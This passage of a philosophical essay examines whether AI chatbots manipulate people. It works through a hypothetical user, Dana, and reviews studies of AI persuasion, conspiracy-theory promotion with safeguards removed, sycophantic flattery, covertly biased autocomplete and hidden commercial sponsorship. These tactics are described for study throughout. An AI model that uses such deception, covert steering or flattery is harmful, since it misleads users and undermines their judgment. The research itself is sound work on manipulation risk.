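Byrnes tentatively concludes that manipulation has no True Name, or at least none that would help with alignment. One commenter disagreed, arguing that any general intelligence has to divide large problems into smaller ones, and that it would not be very intelligent if the parts working on them kept overwriting one another's goals. The commenter concluded that capable minds must already contain some form of non-manipulation, but admitted that this argument doesn't show what the concept is. Byrnes replied that human minds don't consist of such separate parts, and that people stay on course by keeping the larger goal in the background while they work on a detail.

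Byrnes's pessimism is more justified for desires than for beliefs. If an AI changes what someone wants from life, there may be no independent fact about what they should have wanted, whereas there is a fact about whether injuries to cyclists rose. He also wants a definition that could restrain an extremely capable system, but people can use a much rougher one to criticise a misleading answer.

### Doing without a definition

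Some philosophers think that questions in ethics and law can be answered without settling what manipulation is. In *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation*, Barnhill recommends that when people call an online influence manipulative, we find the feature that prompted the charge and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. For instance, if critics object that a political advertisement hides its sponsor, they can debate whether hidden sponsorship is a problem.

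Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, explains why manipulation is wrong, when it is, by appealing to people's rights against interference by others. Most philosophers appeal instead to some non-moral feature of the influence. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to her, objects that her counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people dispute whether manipulative tactics are acceptable. Her proposal is also hard to apply to beliefs. People fairly clearly have a right not to be locked up, but it is much less clear when leaving out a fact violates anyone's rights.

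Sunstein takes a similarly practical approach to law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept of manipulation, but he proposes a legal right against certain forms of it. An approximate definition is enough for that purpose if it picks out the forms that governments should regulate.

These proposals avoid the danger that people argue about a word while a harmful practice continues. They also suit Cohen's view that manipulation is "not even typically bad". He counts many harmless ways of easing social awkwardness as manipulation, so on his account the label alone doesn't show that anyone did wrong. But rules that name particular practices can miss new ones. Someone still has to explain why a new tactic resembles those already listed, and theories of manipulation help with that.

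### Degrees of opportunity in Dana's conversations

If manipulation has no sharp boundary, the reflection test is no worse than other tests for being vague about what counts as a "real chance" to reflect. A defender can then return to the idea that influence is more legitimate the more opportunity it gives someone to reflect. That idea explains why the friend who badgers an indecisive man would do better to give him an hour to think.

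The test helps less with Dana, who has the same opportunity in all five conversations. If it also depends on how easily she could discover what is wrong with the answer, the falsehood in version (c) would oddly count as less manipulative than the omission in version (b), simply because it came with an invitation to ask for sources.

Cohen's criteria distinguish the versions better. Version (a) is far from a clear case of manipulation. Version (d) is close to one, because the construction firm acts for its own benefit, hides its role and influences Dana where she would not expect it. Version (b) is less transparent than it seems, and is closer to a clear case if the developer's training favoured omissions that persuade people.

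Version (c) is more surprising, because Cohen denies that every lie is manipulative. In his example, a grumpy man who knows the way to the market tells a passer-by that he doesn't, just to avoid a conversation. He deceives the passer-by but doesn't otherwise try to influence the passer-by's thinking. By this standard, a false statement about cyclists might on its own be deception without manipulation, while the invitation to check it would count towards manipulation if its purpose was to win Dana's trust.

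On the cluster account, version (e) also naturally counts as manipulative, even though it passed the stricter reading of the reflection test. Cohen holds that someone can manipulate a person with sincere praise, by flattering her at every opportunity because he needs her help. The chatbot's praise similarly plays on Dana's liking for compliments, even though she can see it and the facts are accurate. Whether the chatbot has intentions doesn't matter much, since intention is only part of the cluster. But the account gives no way to tell whether flattering Dana is more manipulative than leaving out the cyclists.

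## Whether open discussion with an AI protects people from false beliefs

In version (c) of Dana's conversation, the chatbot makes a false claim and invites her to question it. The reflection test counts this as legitimate influence. That result is much easier to accept if open discussion tends to favour the truth, as Habermas hoped when he wrote of the force of the better argument. If people leave such discussions believing false claims as readily as true ones, it is hard to see how the chance to discuss them has helped.

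### Armstrong's any-belief argument

Stuart Armstrong, who denied that there is a sharp boundary between explanation and manipulation, worried that an AI could get the results of dubious methods of persuasion using only a quiet, rational chat. He made this argument in the discussion below his short post *Hacking humans* (2017), where he observed that people often judge methods of persuasion by how well they work. They accept a quiet, rational chat of twenty minutes, have doubts about someone raving to a large mob, and call it brainwashing to keep a person awake for twenty days while repeating the same thing.

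One commenter asked whether people object to brainwashing because it is effective. Armstrong thought that was part of the reason. When the commenter asked when such influence is bad, Armstrong gave a formal answer. If an AI can convince any person of any belief under some condition, such as open discussion, then that condition isn't enough to constrain the AI's power, because the AI could equally have convinced that person of the opposite. The process is also unlikely to be truth-tracking, meaning that it is unlikely to lead people to believe a claim more often when it is true than when it is false.

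Armstrong was right to write "unlikely", because an AI with this power might choose to argue only for true claims, and people's beliefs would then be very reliable. But that reliability would come from the AI's honesty, and the chance to discuss the claims would have contributed nothing.

Some invented numbers help to show what a person's conviction is worth as evidence. Suppose an AI argues for 200 claims, of which 100 are true and 100 are false. If listeners become convinced of 80 per cent of the true claims and 80 per cent of the false ones, they accept 160 claims, and half of those are true. That is no better than picking claims at random. If they become convinced of 80 per cent of the true claims but only 40 per cent of the false ones, they accept 120 claims, of which 80 are true. Even odds have become two to one. The general rule is:

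odds after being convinced = odds before × (rate of conviction for true claims ÷ rate of conviction for false claims)

Discussion can fail to protect people even when the AI convinces them of few claims, true or false, because only the ratio of the two rates matters. If listeners become convinced of 10 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, the AI has little power over them, but their conviction is still no evidence that a claim is true. Armstrong allowed for such cases by noting that his condition is sufficient, but not necessary, to show that discussion doesn't protect people.

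The proportion of true claims among those the AI argues for also matters. Suppose only one in five is true, and listeners are convinced by 80 per cent of the true claims and 40 per cent of the false ones. The odds that a claim is true rise from one to four before the conversation to one to two among the claims listeners accept, so two thirds of what they come to believe is false. Whoever chooses what the AI argues for can therefore leave listeners with mostly false new beliefs, even when true claims are moderately more convincing.

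### Conspiracy theories argued from both sides

To test whether discussion favours the truth, researchers must have the same AI argue for both true and false claims. An early study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), reported that conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories and that the effect lasted. But the chatbot argued only against the theories, so a persuader that could convince people of anything would have produced the same result.

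*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,724 Americans, that tested whether an AI could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Each participant described a theory they were unsure about, such as one about the assassination of President Kennedy, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that argued either for the theory or against it. Participants could send up to ten messages but could stop after two, and they rated their confidence again immediately afterwards.

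| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.8 | −11.2 |

With the safeguards removed, the model raised belief in the conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. OpenAI's normal safeguards made little difference. The gap between the increase and the decrease was not statistically significant in either experiment. If we treat the theories as false, which Costello and colleagues accept is not right for every conspiracy theory, open discussion gave the truth no advantage on average.

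The averages may hide an advantage for the truth. When the model had no safeguards, 16 per cent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. If only a shift that large counts as being convinced, the ratio is two to one, as in the invented example. But Costello and colleagues noticed the pattern only after looking at the data, and they describe the two directions as comparable in the experiment with the standard model. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that discussion favours the truth when people change their minds completely.

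A conversation can feel open and informative to someone it is misleading. With the safeguards removed, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 compared with 3.8 out of 5) and said they had learned more new information from them. They found the model that promoted the theories more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. They considered the two models about equally unbiased. This may be partly because everyone had picked a theory that seemed partly credible to them, so a model arguing against it was also challenging their judgment.

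Under the accuracy instruction, the model still had to argue for its assigned side, but it was not allowed to lie or invent evidence. Its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by more than half, while its power to argue against them hardly changed. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really do so. Often it began by making the case but ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate facts. Those conversations lowered belief by about 14 points. Even when the model did promote the theory, it was less persuasive than it had been without the instruction.

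In all three experiments, participants could ask the same questions, raise the same doubts and leave at the same point. A restriction on the persuader gave truth an advantage. This is strong evidence that a chance to question a persuader is not enough to protect people, although the researchers ran the experiments one after another and did not randomly assign people between them.

The model told to be accurate still raised belief in conspiracy theories by nearly 5 points, even though automated fact-checking gave its claims an average accuracy of 90 out of 100. It presented suggestive facts without their context. The versions without the accuracy instruction didn't depend on constant lying either. In the most accurate quarter of conversations, arguments for the theories still raised belief by 13.4 points with the safeguards removed and 9.7 points with the standard model.

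### Letting people answer back

Conspiracy theories are an unusual subject, and the participants hadn't made up their minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study of ordinary political issues. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 positions on issues such as healthcare, housing and immigration. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

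Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 persuaded people more when people could answer back. Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message, while others had a conversation with the same model. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation added another 2.9. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation added another 3.6.

This result is a problem for the view that discussion protects people from false beliefs. But a defender of the reflection test can fairly reply that a conversation lets people raise their own objections and hear them answered, which is how good reasons are supposed to persuade. The size of the shift can't settle the matter, because many of the positions were neither plainly true nor plainly false. People disagree about immigration policy, for example, for reasons that fact-checking can't resolve.

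The researchers gave the models eight persuasion strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. The most effective was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

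The models seemed to change minds by informing people, which on its own would support the reflection test, but the information became less accurate as they gave more of it. Automated checking, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when the model concentrated on facts and evidence and 78 per cent under the other strategies. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. When the researchers used a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, open-source models became more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

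The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, which suggests that inaccuracy was a by-product of producing so many claims. The test was weak, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. And even if false claims are no more persuasive than true ones, people are poorly protected from false beliefs unless they discount the false claims.

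### Whether listeners notice false claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on this. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Three experiments were about ten British policy proposals, and the fourth was about donations to charity. Participants didn't know whether they were writing to a person or an AI, and the AI systems included newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

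Listeners seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Accurate and inaccurate claims were equally associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion.

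These correlations need to be interpreted with caution because participants influence what a chatbot says to them. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot. Their conversations will be very different, partly because of what each of them writes. Random assignment therefore reveals the effect of being assigned to a chatbot but not, without further assumptions, the effect of what the chatbot said. Similarly, a sceptical participant may draw out more claims, or different ones, than a trusting participant. The near-zero correlation is still evidence against the idea that people readily notice when a persuader is misinforming them, since noticing should have produced some relationship.

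### Speed and the time to think

Another commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that the problem had much to do with AI, since being a computer doesn't give anyone "charisma powers". Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI is more persuasive than people, and gave the people as many advantages as they could. Some had qualified through a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to research them. Prizes were as high as £1,000.

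| Human persuaders | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it made them no significantly more or less persuasive. In the experiment on donations, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

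The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters on policy when the researchers made it match the length and speed of their replies. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With the AI restricted in this way, the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

This result could support the reflection test. Nobody can think through 37 claims in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes, and the researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to evaluate claims and argue against them. If so, the slower AI persuaded less because it gave people more time to think, and a real opportunity to reflect must include time during the conversation as well as after it.

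However, the slower AI also gave people less information, and participants rated its arguments as weaker. Psychologists have found that changes of attitude tend to fade faster when people haven't thought carefully about the arguments. If the fast AI worked by leaving people too little time to think, its influence should therefore have faded faster than the debaters' and canvassers'. But five to ten months later, the AI had kept 14 per cent of its effect and the human persuaders 5 per cent. An experiment could separate the effect of speed from that of information by giving everyone the same 37 claims and varying only the time between messages.

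### How far the persuaders' power reached

On average, these systems shifted people's beliefs but did not make them certain. Someone who starts at 50 on the conspiracy scale and moves by the average amount ends at about 64, still nearer to unsure than to certain. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining every feature that had proved persuasive would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

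In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking with the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking with the various human persuaders. This is a remarkable result for a 15-minute conversation, but slightly more than half of the opponents did not change sides. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the group that answered again months later.

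The choice of topics also made persuasion easier. The debaters picked policies they expected to argue for well, and the participants in the conspiracy experiments picked theories they already half believed. Nobody tried to convince people that they had no parents or that London is in France. The experiments therefore don't satisfy Armstrong's condition, and they don't show how close future systems might come to satisfying it.

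But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Discussion no longer favors true beliefs over false ones if people are as easy to persuade of false claims as of true ones, even if they are hard to persuade of either. On average, the results are close to this when people discuss conspiracy theories they are unsure about with an AI that is allowed to say anything.

A better defense of the reflection test is that the participants never had a real opportunity to reflect and discuss. They were free to disagree, but they had only minutes to think before answering and talked only to the persuader. An outsider can make a large difference. In the conspiracy experiments, a second AI session that corrected the false claims more than reversed the newly acquired beliefs. So the evidence refutes the claim that being able to question the persuader is enough, but not the claim that time, independent sources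 and another person to talk to are enough together.

These conversations were also unlike most real ones, because researchers paid people to hear an argument they hadn't asked for. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined how people use an AI when they choose to bring political matters to it, and found that 89.5 per cent of what they wrote was to find information, write or work on documents. These people decide what to ask, and the AI usually has no instruction to change their minds.

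### People who ask their own questions

Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, studied this more ordinary situation. They first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. About a third of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used one to look for political information.

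They then ran trials with 2,858 other people. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, half true and half false, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from Mistral) or an internet search engine, and rated the statements again. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, including among people who used a chatbot.

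But the search engine had about the same effect, and people using it had nobody to argue with. The simplest explanation for both results is that the chatbots and the websites were mostly accurate. There is no sign in the trial that being able to discuss the answers added any protection.

The trial found that people gained about the same amount from chatbots as from search engines, but it did not show that the two are equivalent. Before the trial, the researchers decided to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 on their statistical scale as negligible. They estimated the difference at 0.02, with plausible values from −0.09 to 0.13. To show equivalence, that whole range would have to fall within the negligible zone, but it extends past both ends. Chatbots might therefore be somewhat worse than search engines, or somewhat better. For comparison, the overall gain from researching a topic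 was 0.26.

In a further trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the participant already believed, a deliberate form of sycophancy. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to people's belief in the true and false statements. This seems to conflict with the large effects in the persuasion experiments. One possible reason is that participants were looking for facts and steered the conversation towards them. Another is that a model arguing for random sides will push some people towards the truth and others away from it, so the effects cancel out on average. The trial therefore doesn't show that a chatbot consistently arguing for a falsehood would be harmless.

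Other studies of learning from chatbots have found mixed results. *AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports two nationally representative experiments in the United States, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no internet resources, and their results were mostly similar to those of people who used Google. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* compares GPT-4o with Google News. People who used GPT-4o said they had learned more, but they were worse at recognising misinformation, especially when they used it as a chatbot. As in the conspiracy experiments, people's feeling of having learned something was a poor guide to whether they were better informed.

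The trials by Luettgau and colleagues covered one country and one election, and used short sessions with models that had no internet access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a summary for general readers, adds that models change with each release, so the same trial might give different results with later models.

### Dana's odds

Dana asks her own question, as the participants in these trials did. Suppose that nine out of ten claims her chatbot makes about roads are true, and that questioning it doesn't help her tell the true claims from the false ones. The odds that any given claim is true are then nine to one both before and after she questions it. She will be right to believe most of what she hears, but because the chatbot is usually accurate, not because she can discuss its answers.

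In version (c), the claim about cyclists is one of the false ones. The experiments suggest that Dana is unlikely to notice this from the conversation. If she accepts the AI's invitation to ask for evidence, she may get a longer list of claims from the same source. She would probably have to check a different source to find the mistake.

A developer could prevent version (c) by getting the chatbot to say only what is accurate. That wouldn't add the figure on cyclists missing from version (b), which contains nothing a fact-checker would correct. A model strictly instructed to tell the truth still moved people towards conspiracy theories.

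## Whether people use the chance to reflect, and what reflection undoes

Dana has a month to reflect before the vote, but she may not use it. The value of that opportunity depends on how often people reflect when they have the chance, and on how much of a false belief disappears when they do.

### Believing first and checking later

Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and that people reject it afterwards if they find it false. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert saw a way to test these views. If Spinoza was right, people who can't finish thinking about a false claim should end up believing it.

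Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, showed people true and false statements and sometimes interrupted them while they were taking the statements in. The interruptions made people more likely to treat false statements as true. In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert and other colleagues gave people false information about a criminal defendant or a college student. Having to hurry or do a second task at the same time made people believe more of it. Participants then chose the defendant's sentence or rated how much they liked the student, so false beliefs could affect their judgments.

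On this view, rejecting a claim takes time and attention that accepting it does not. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* points out that people looking for health information online are often stressed or in a hurry, so they may never check what they find.

Other psychologists doubt that people accept everything they understand. *More than true or false* describes experiments by Tobias Richter and colleagues in which people read a statement word by word and judged only whether the last word was spelled correctly. They took longer to answer "yes" when the statement was false. Other researchers found a similar effect with statements that contradicted people's opinions. Readers therefore seem to check some claims without trying to. People can also remember a claim without having decided whether it is true. *Remembering the truth or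 falsity of advertising claims* sets out the model named after Descartes, in which a claim stays in memory with no "true" or "false" tag until the person evaluates it or gets evidence.

Richter's false statements contradicted what people already knew. Dana knows no figures on cyclists, so a false claim about them would not slow her down. For claims like that, three newer experiments in *Illusory implications* support Gilbert. People incidentally came across statements such as that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903. These changed how true they later found different statements, such as that the race went ahead during both world wars. Ratings of the later statements went up or down depending on what the earlier ones implied, whereas familiarity alone should have made them all seem truer.

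Rejecting a claim does not always remove its effects. Psychologists call it the "continued influence effect" when people keep reasoning from misinformation after reading a correction. In a typical experiment, people read a news report that a cupboard in a burning warehouse held paint and gas cylinders, then a correction that the cupboard was empty. Many remember the correction but still mention the paint when they explain the smoke.

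People may also have a reason to dismiss a correction if they expect its source to be wrong fairly often. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, participants expected an AI fact-checker to be right only about 70 per cent of the time. After it had corrected false claims, their acceptance of those claims still correlated strongly with their prior views. That doesn't show that they ignored the corrections, since the correlation would remain even if everyone's acceptance fell by the same amount.

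### Correcting a conversation with another conversation

In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. Participants whom it had persuaded of a theory received an unusually thorough correction. They read a notice saying that the model might have misled them, and answered questions to show that they had understood. They then talked to a second AI, which had the whole earlier conversation and the first model's instructions, and which rebutted the false claims in detail.

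Among people who had talked to the model without safeguards, belief fell by 17.7 points out of 100, ending 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. Among those who had talked to the standard model, it fell by 14.6 points, ending 3.2 points below its starting level.

Although this seems to leave nothing of the original deception, people who were misled and then corrected ended with a stronger belief in the theory than the other half of the participants, who had heard only the case against it and whose belief had fallen by 12 to 13 points. The gap was roughly 6 points without safeguards and 10 with the standard model. It may be a remnant of the deception, as research on continued influence would predict. It may also have arisen because the corrective AI had to rebut particular claims, while the other AI had to argue against the theory as a whole.

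Participants rated their belief immediately after the correction, so it is unknown whether the old belief returned later. They re-rated only the theory they had discussed. The first conversation had also made them more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories and more trusting of AI, and the researchers did not check whether the correction reversed either effect.

The correction also gave people much more than a chance to reflect. Unlike Dana, they were told that they had been deceived, and they went through the deception with a well-informed partner. Every misled participant received both the notice and the second conversation, so the experiment can't show how much the notice would have achieved alone, even though a notice is much closer to what people usually get.

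### Warnings that people believe

Researchers at Cornell University have tested notices of this kind with AI writing assistants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote a short essay on standardised tests in education while an AI suggested phrases in favour of them. On a five-point scale, their opinions were nearly half a point more favourable to the tests than those of people who wrote without help. The shift also appeared in the about 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. A plain list of the same arguments had less effect.

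The second experiment covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking, and measured opinions weeks beforehand. Some of the 1,097 participants read a warning about the AI's bias before they wrote, and others read an explanation immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinion. Most people who saw biased suggestions thought the AI was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. In the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called this "the subtlest of manipulations".

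How long such shifts last is unknown. An earlier study of the same kind, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), describes the change as probably temporary. The researchers later sent participants an explanation, and the 1,469 people who completed it typically spent under two minutes on it.

*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of 1,291 writing sessions, may help explain why warnings fail here. It concluded that people with an opinionated assistant stop searching their own memories for ideas and start evaluating and developing the AI's. Such a writer is thinking about considerations the AI chose, even if she thinks hard and rejects half of what she sees. A warning about bias doesn't supply the considerations the AI left out.

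Labeling a message as AI-written may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Nearly everyone who was given a label believed it. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the labels made no significant difference. This is not irrational, because the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, and learning that an AI wrote an accurate argument is a weak reason to doubt it.

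A warning label can also give people a good reason to doubt a chatbot without much reducing its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner above the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and saw it as less objective than people who saw no banner did, but they were about as sure that they were in the right and about as unwilling to make amends.

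The result doesn't rule out a small benefit. The explicit warnings reduced people's sense of being right by 0.08 or 0.09 on a standardised scale. That is below 0.15, which the researchers had set before the experiment as the smallest effect worth caring about, but the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2. But people felt just as understood and cared for with the warning as without it, and flattery may work through those feelings. If so, Dana could believe a warning about the flattering chatbot in version (e) and still enjoy its compliments.

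Version (d), with its hidden sponsor, resembles a shopping study. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 people choose a book from it.

| How people shopped | Share choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
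| Chatbot promoting sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot promoting them while hiding its aim | 40.7% |

The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent was not statistically significant. Without a warning, only 22 per cent of the people using the promoting chatbot noticed any steering, and 15 per cent did when the chatbot hid its aim.

Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept it. They chose again after learning which books had been sponsored. The share keeping the book then fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups that had talked to a chatbot that promoted books, including the group with labels. Most people who had kept their book the first time kept it again. That may have been sensible, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random and they were no worse than the rest.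 The same reasoning would not justify keeping a false belief about cyclists.

### A warning that works against the truth

One kind of warning, that a chatbot is politically biased, has clearly made it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. It was instructed to stay truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party.

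Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less, with the strongest warning. The share of firm believers who dropped the belief completely also fell, from 34 to 22 per cent. Judging by the transcripts, people who had read the warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

The AI was right, at least according to the economists, and arguing back helped people keep their mistakes. By the reflection test, this still looks like a success, because people questioned the AI instead of absorbing what it told them. But the warning gave them a motive to resist that would have been just as strong against a true claim as against a false one, and it didn't help them tell the two apart.

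### Leaving the thinking to the AI

Warnings assume that people will do the checking once they have a reason to. Some researchers worry that they will leave it to the machine. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, start from cognitive offloading, which is using something outside one's head to save mental effort, as when people store phone numbers in a phone. They define *belief* offloading as using an outside resource to form, keep or revise a belief, and give three conditions for it:

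1. The person adopts the belief partly because of what the AI told her.
2. She goes on to reason or act on it.
3. It lasts, and keeps guiding her in other situations.

In an example from Guingrich and colleagues, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, a posh supermarket. She keeps going there and gradually comes to see herself as the kind of person who shops there, though on her own she might have chosen the cheaper Aldi. She may feel throughout that she is making up her own mind. They stress that this can still be belief offloading, because the first condition for belief offloading concerns what caused the belief.

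Their paper is conceptual and presents no data, and its three conditions are broad. A patient who believes her doctor, follows the advice and remembers it for years seems to meet all three, with the doctor in place of the AI. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI generates and frames beliefs the person wouldn't have reached alone, rather than just passing them on, but good doctors do that too. Scale is the more distinctive worry, since millions of people use the same few chatbots and a change to one of them could shift all its users' beliefs in the same direction.

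There is some direct evidence that people rely on an AI for judgments they could make themselves. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants classified samples of dark and light cells. The task was easy, and the evidence was on the screen. Some participants also received advice from a simulated AI that was wrong about one type of sample. People working alone misclassified 4 per cent of those samples, while people with the AI's advice misclassified 35 per cent.

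Warning people that the AI could be wrong lowered their error rate only to 32 per cent while they had its advice. The warning helped more afterwards, when everyone worked without AI. People who had received it then got 15 per cent of these samples wrong, compared with 24 per cent for people who had not. So failing to use a chance to reflect can lead to errors even when reflecting would take seconds, and the errors can continue after the advice is gone.

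These experiments show that people seldom use the chance to reflect while the AI is influencing them. They don't show how many people would look something up if they had a month, as Dana does, because they measured people's judgments during or soon after a session with the AI. Someone who accepts a claim today may hear a neighbour contradict it next week.

### An AI that asks questions

If people don't reflect unprompted, an AI could prompt them. Li, Qian and colleagues tried this with 1,173 Americans in groups of three in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026). Everyone read a neutral introduction to a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated their support on a seven-point scale. They then spent seven minutes on one of three activities before discussing the policy with their group by text.

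One group of participants talked to an AI that asked questions and had instructions to stay neutral. It helped them state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. If they asked for facts, it told them to search for themselves. Another group answered similar questions alone, in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video.

| Before the discussion | Share who changed their rating in these minutes | Average change in these minutes | Average change by the end |
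|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection with the AI | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Reflection alone, in writing | 23.0% | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.79 |

The AI's questions got more people to reconsider. But 17 per cent changed their rating after watching an unrelated video, so some of this movement was probably second thoughts or careless answering. By the end, all three sets of participants had moved about equally far, because those who had watched the video changed their minds more during the group discussion. The guided reflection seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have produced anyway.

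Reflecting with the AI improved the groups' scores on a standard measure of how well people justify their views and respond to others in discussion, and the benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed. The same AI model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, though the researchers checked its scores against another model's and against human judgments of 108 messages.

Reflecting alone helped less. It left people with more extreme positions than the video did, and it did not detectably improve the discussions. Li and colleagues connect this with a theory that human reasoning evolved for arguing with others, so people thinking alone mostly collect support for what they already believe. This is another reason the reflection test should require discussion as well as time.

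Li and colleagues take the equal overall change as a sign that the AI did not steer anyone. The direction of change didn't differ between the three sets either. This is reasonable evidence about an AI built to be neutral, but the researchers say that ordinary chatbots, which people use to get answers, may behave differently.

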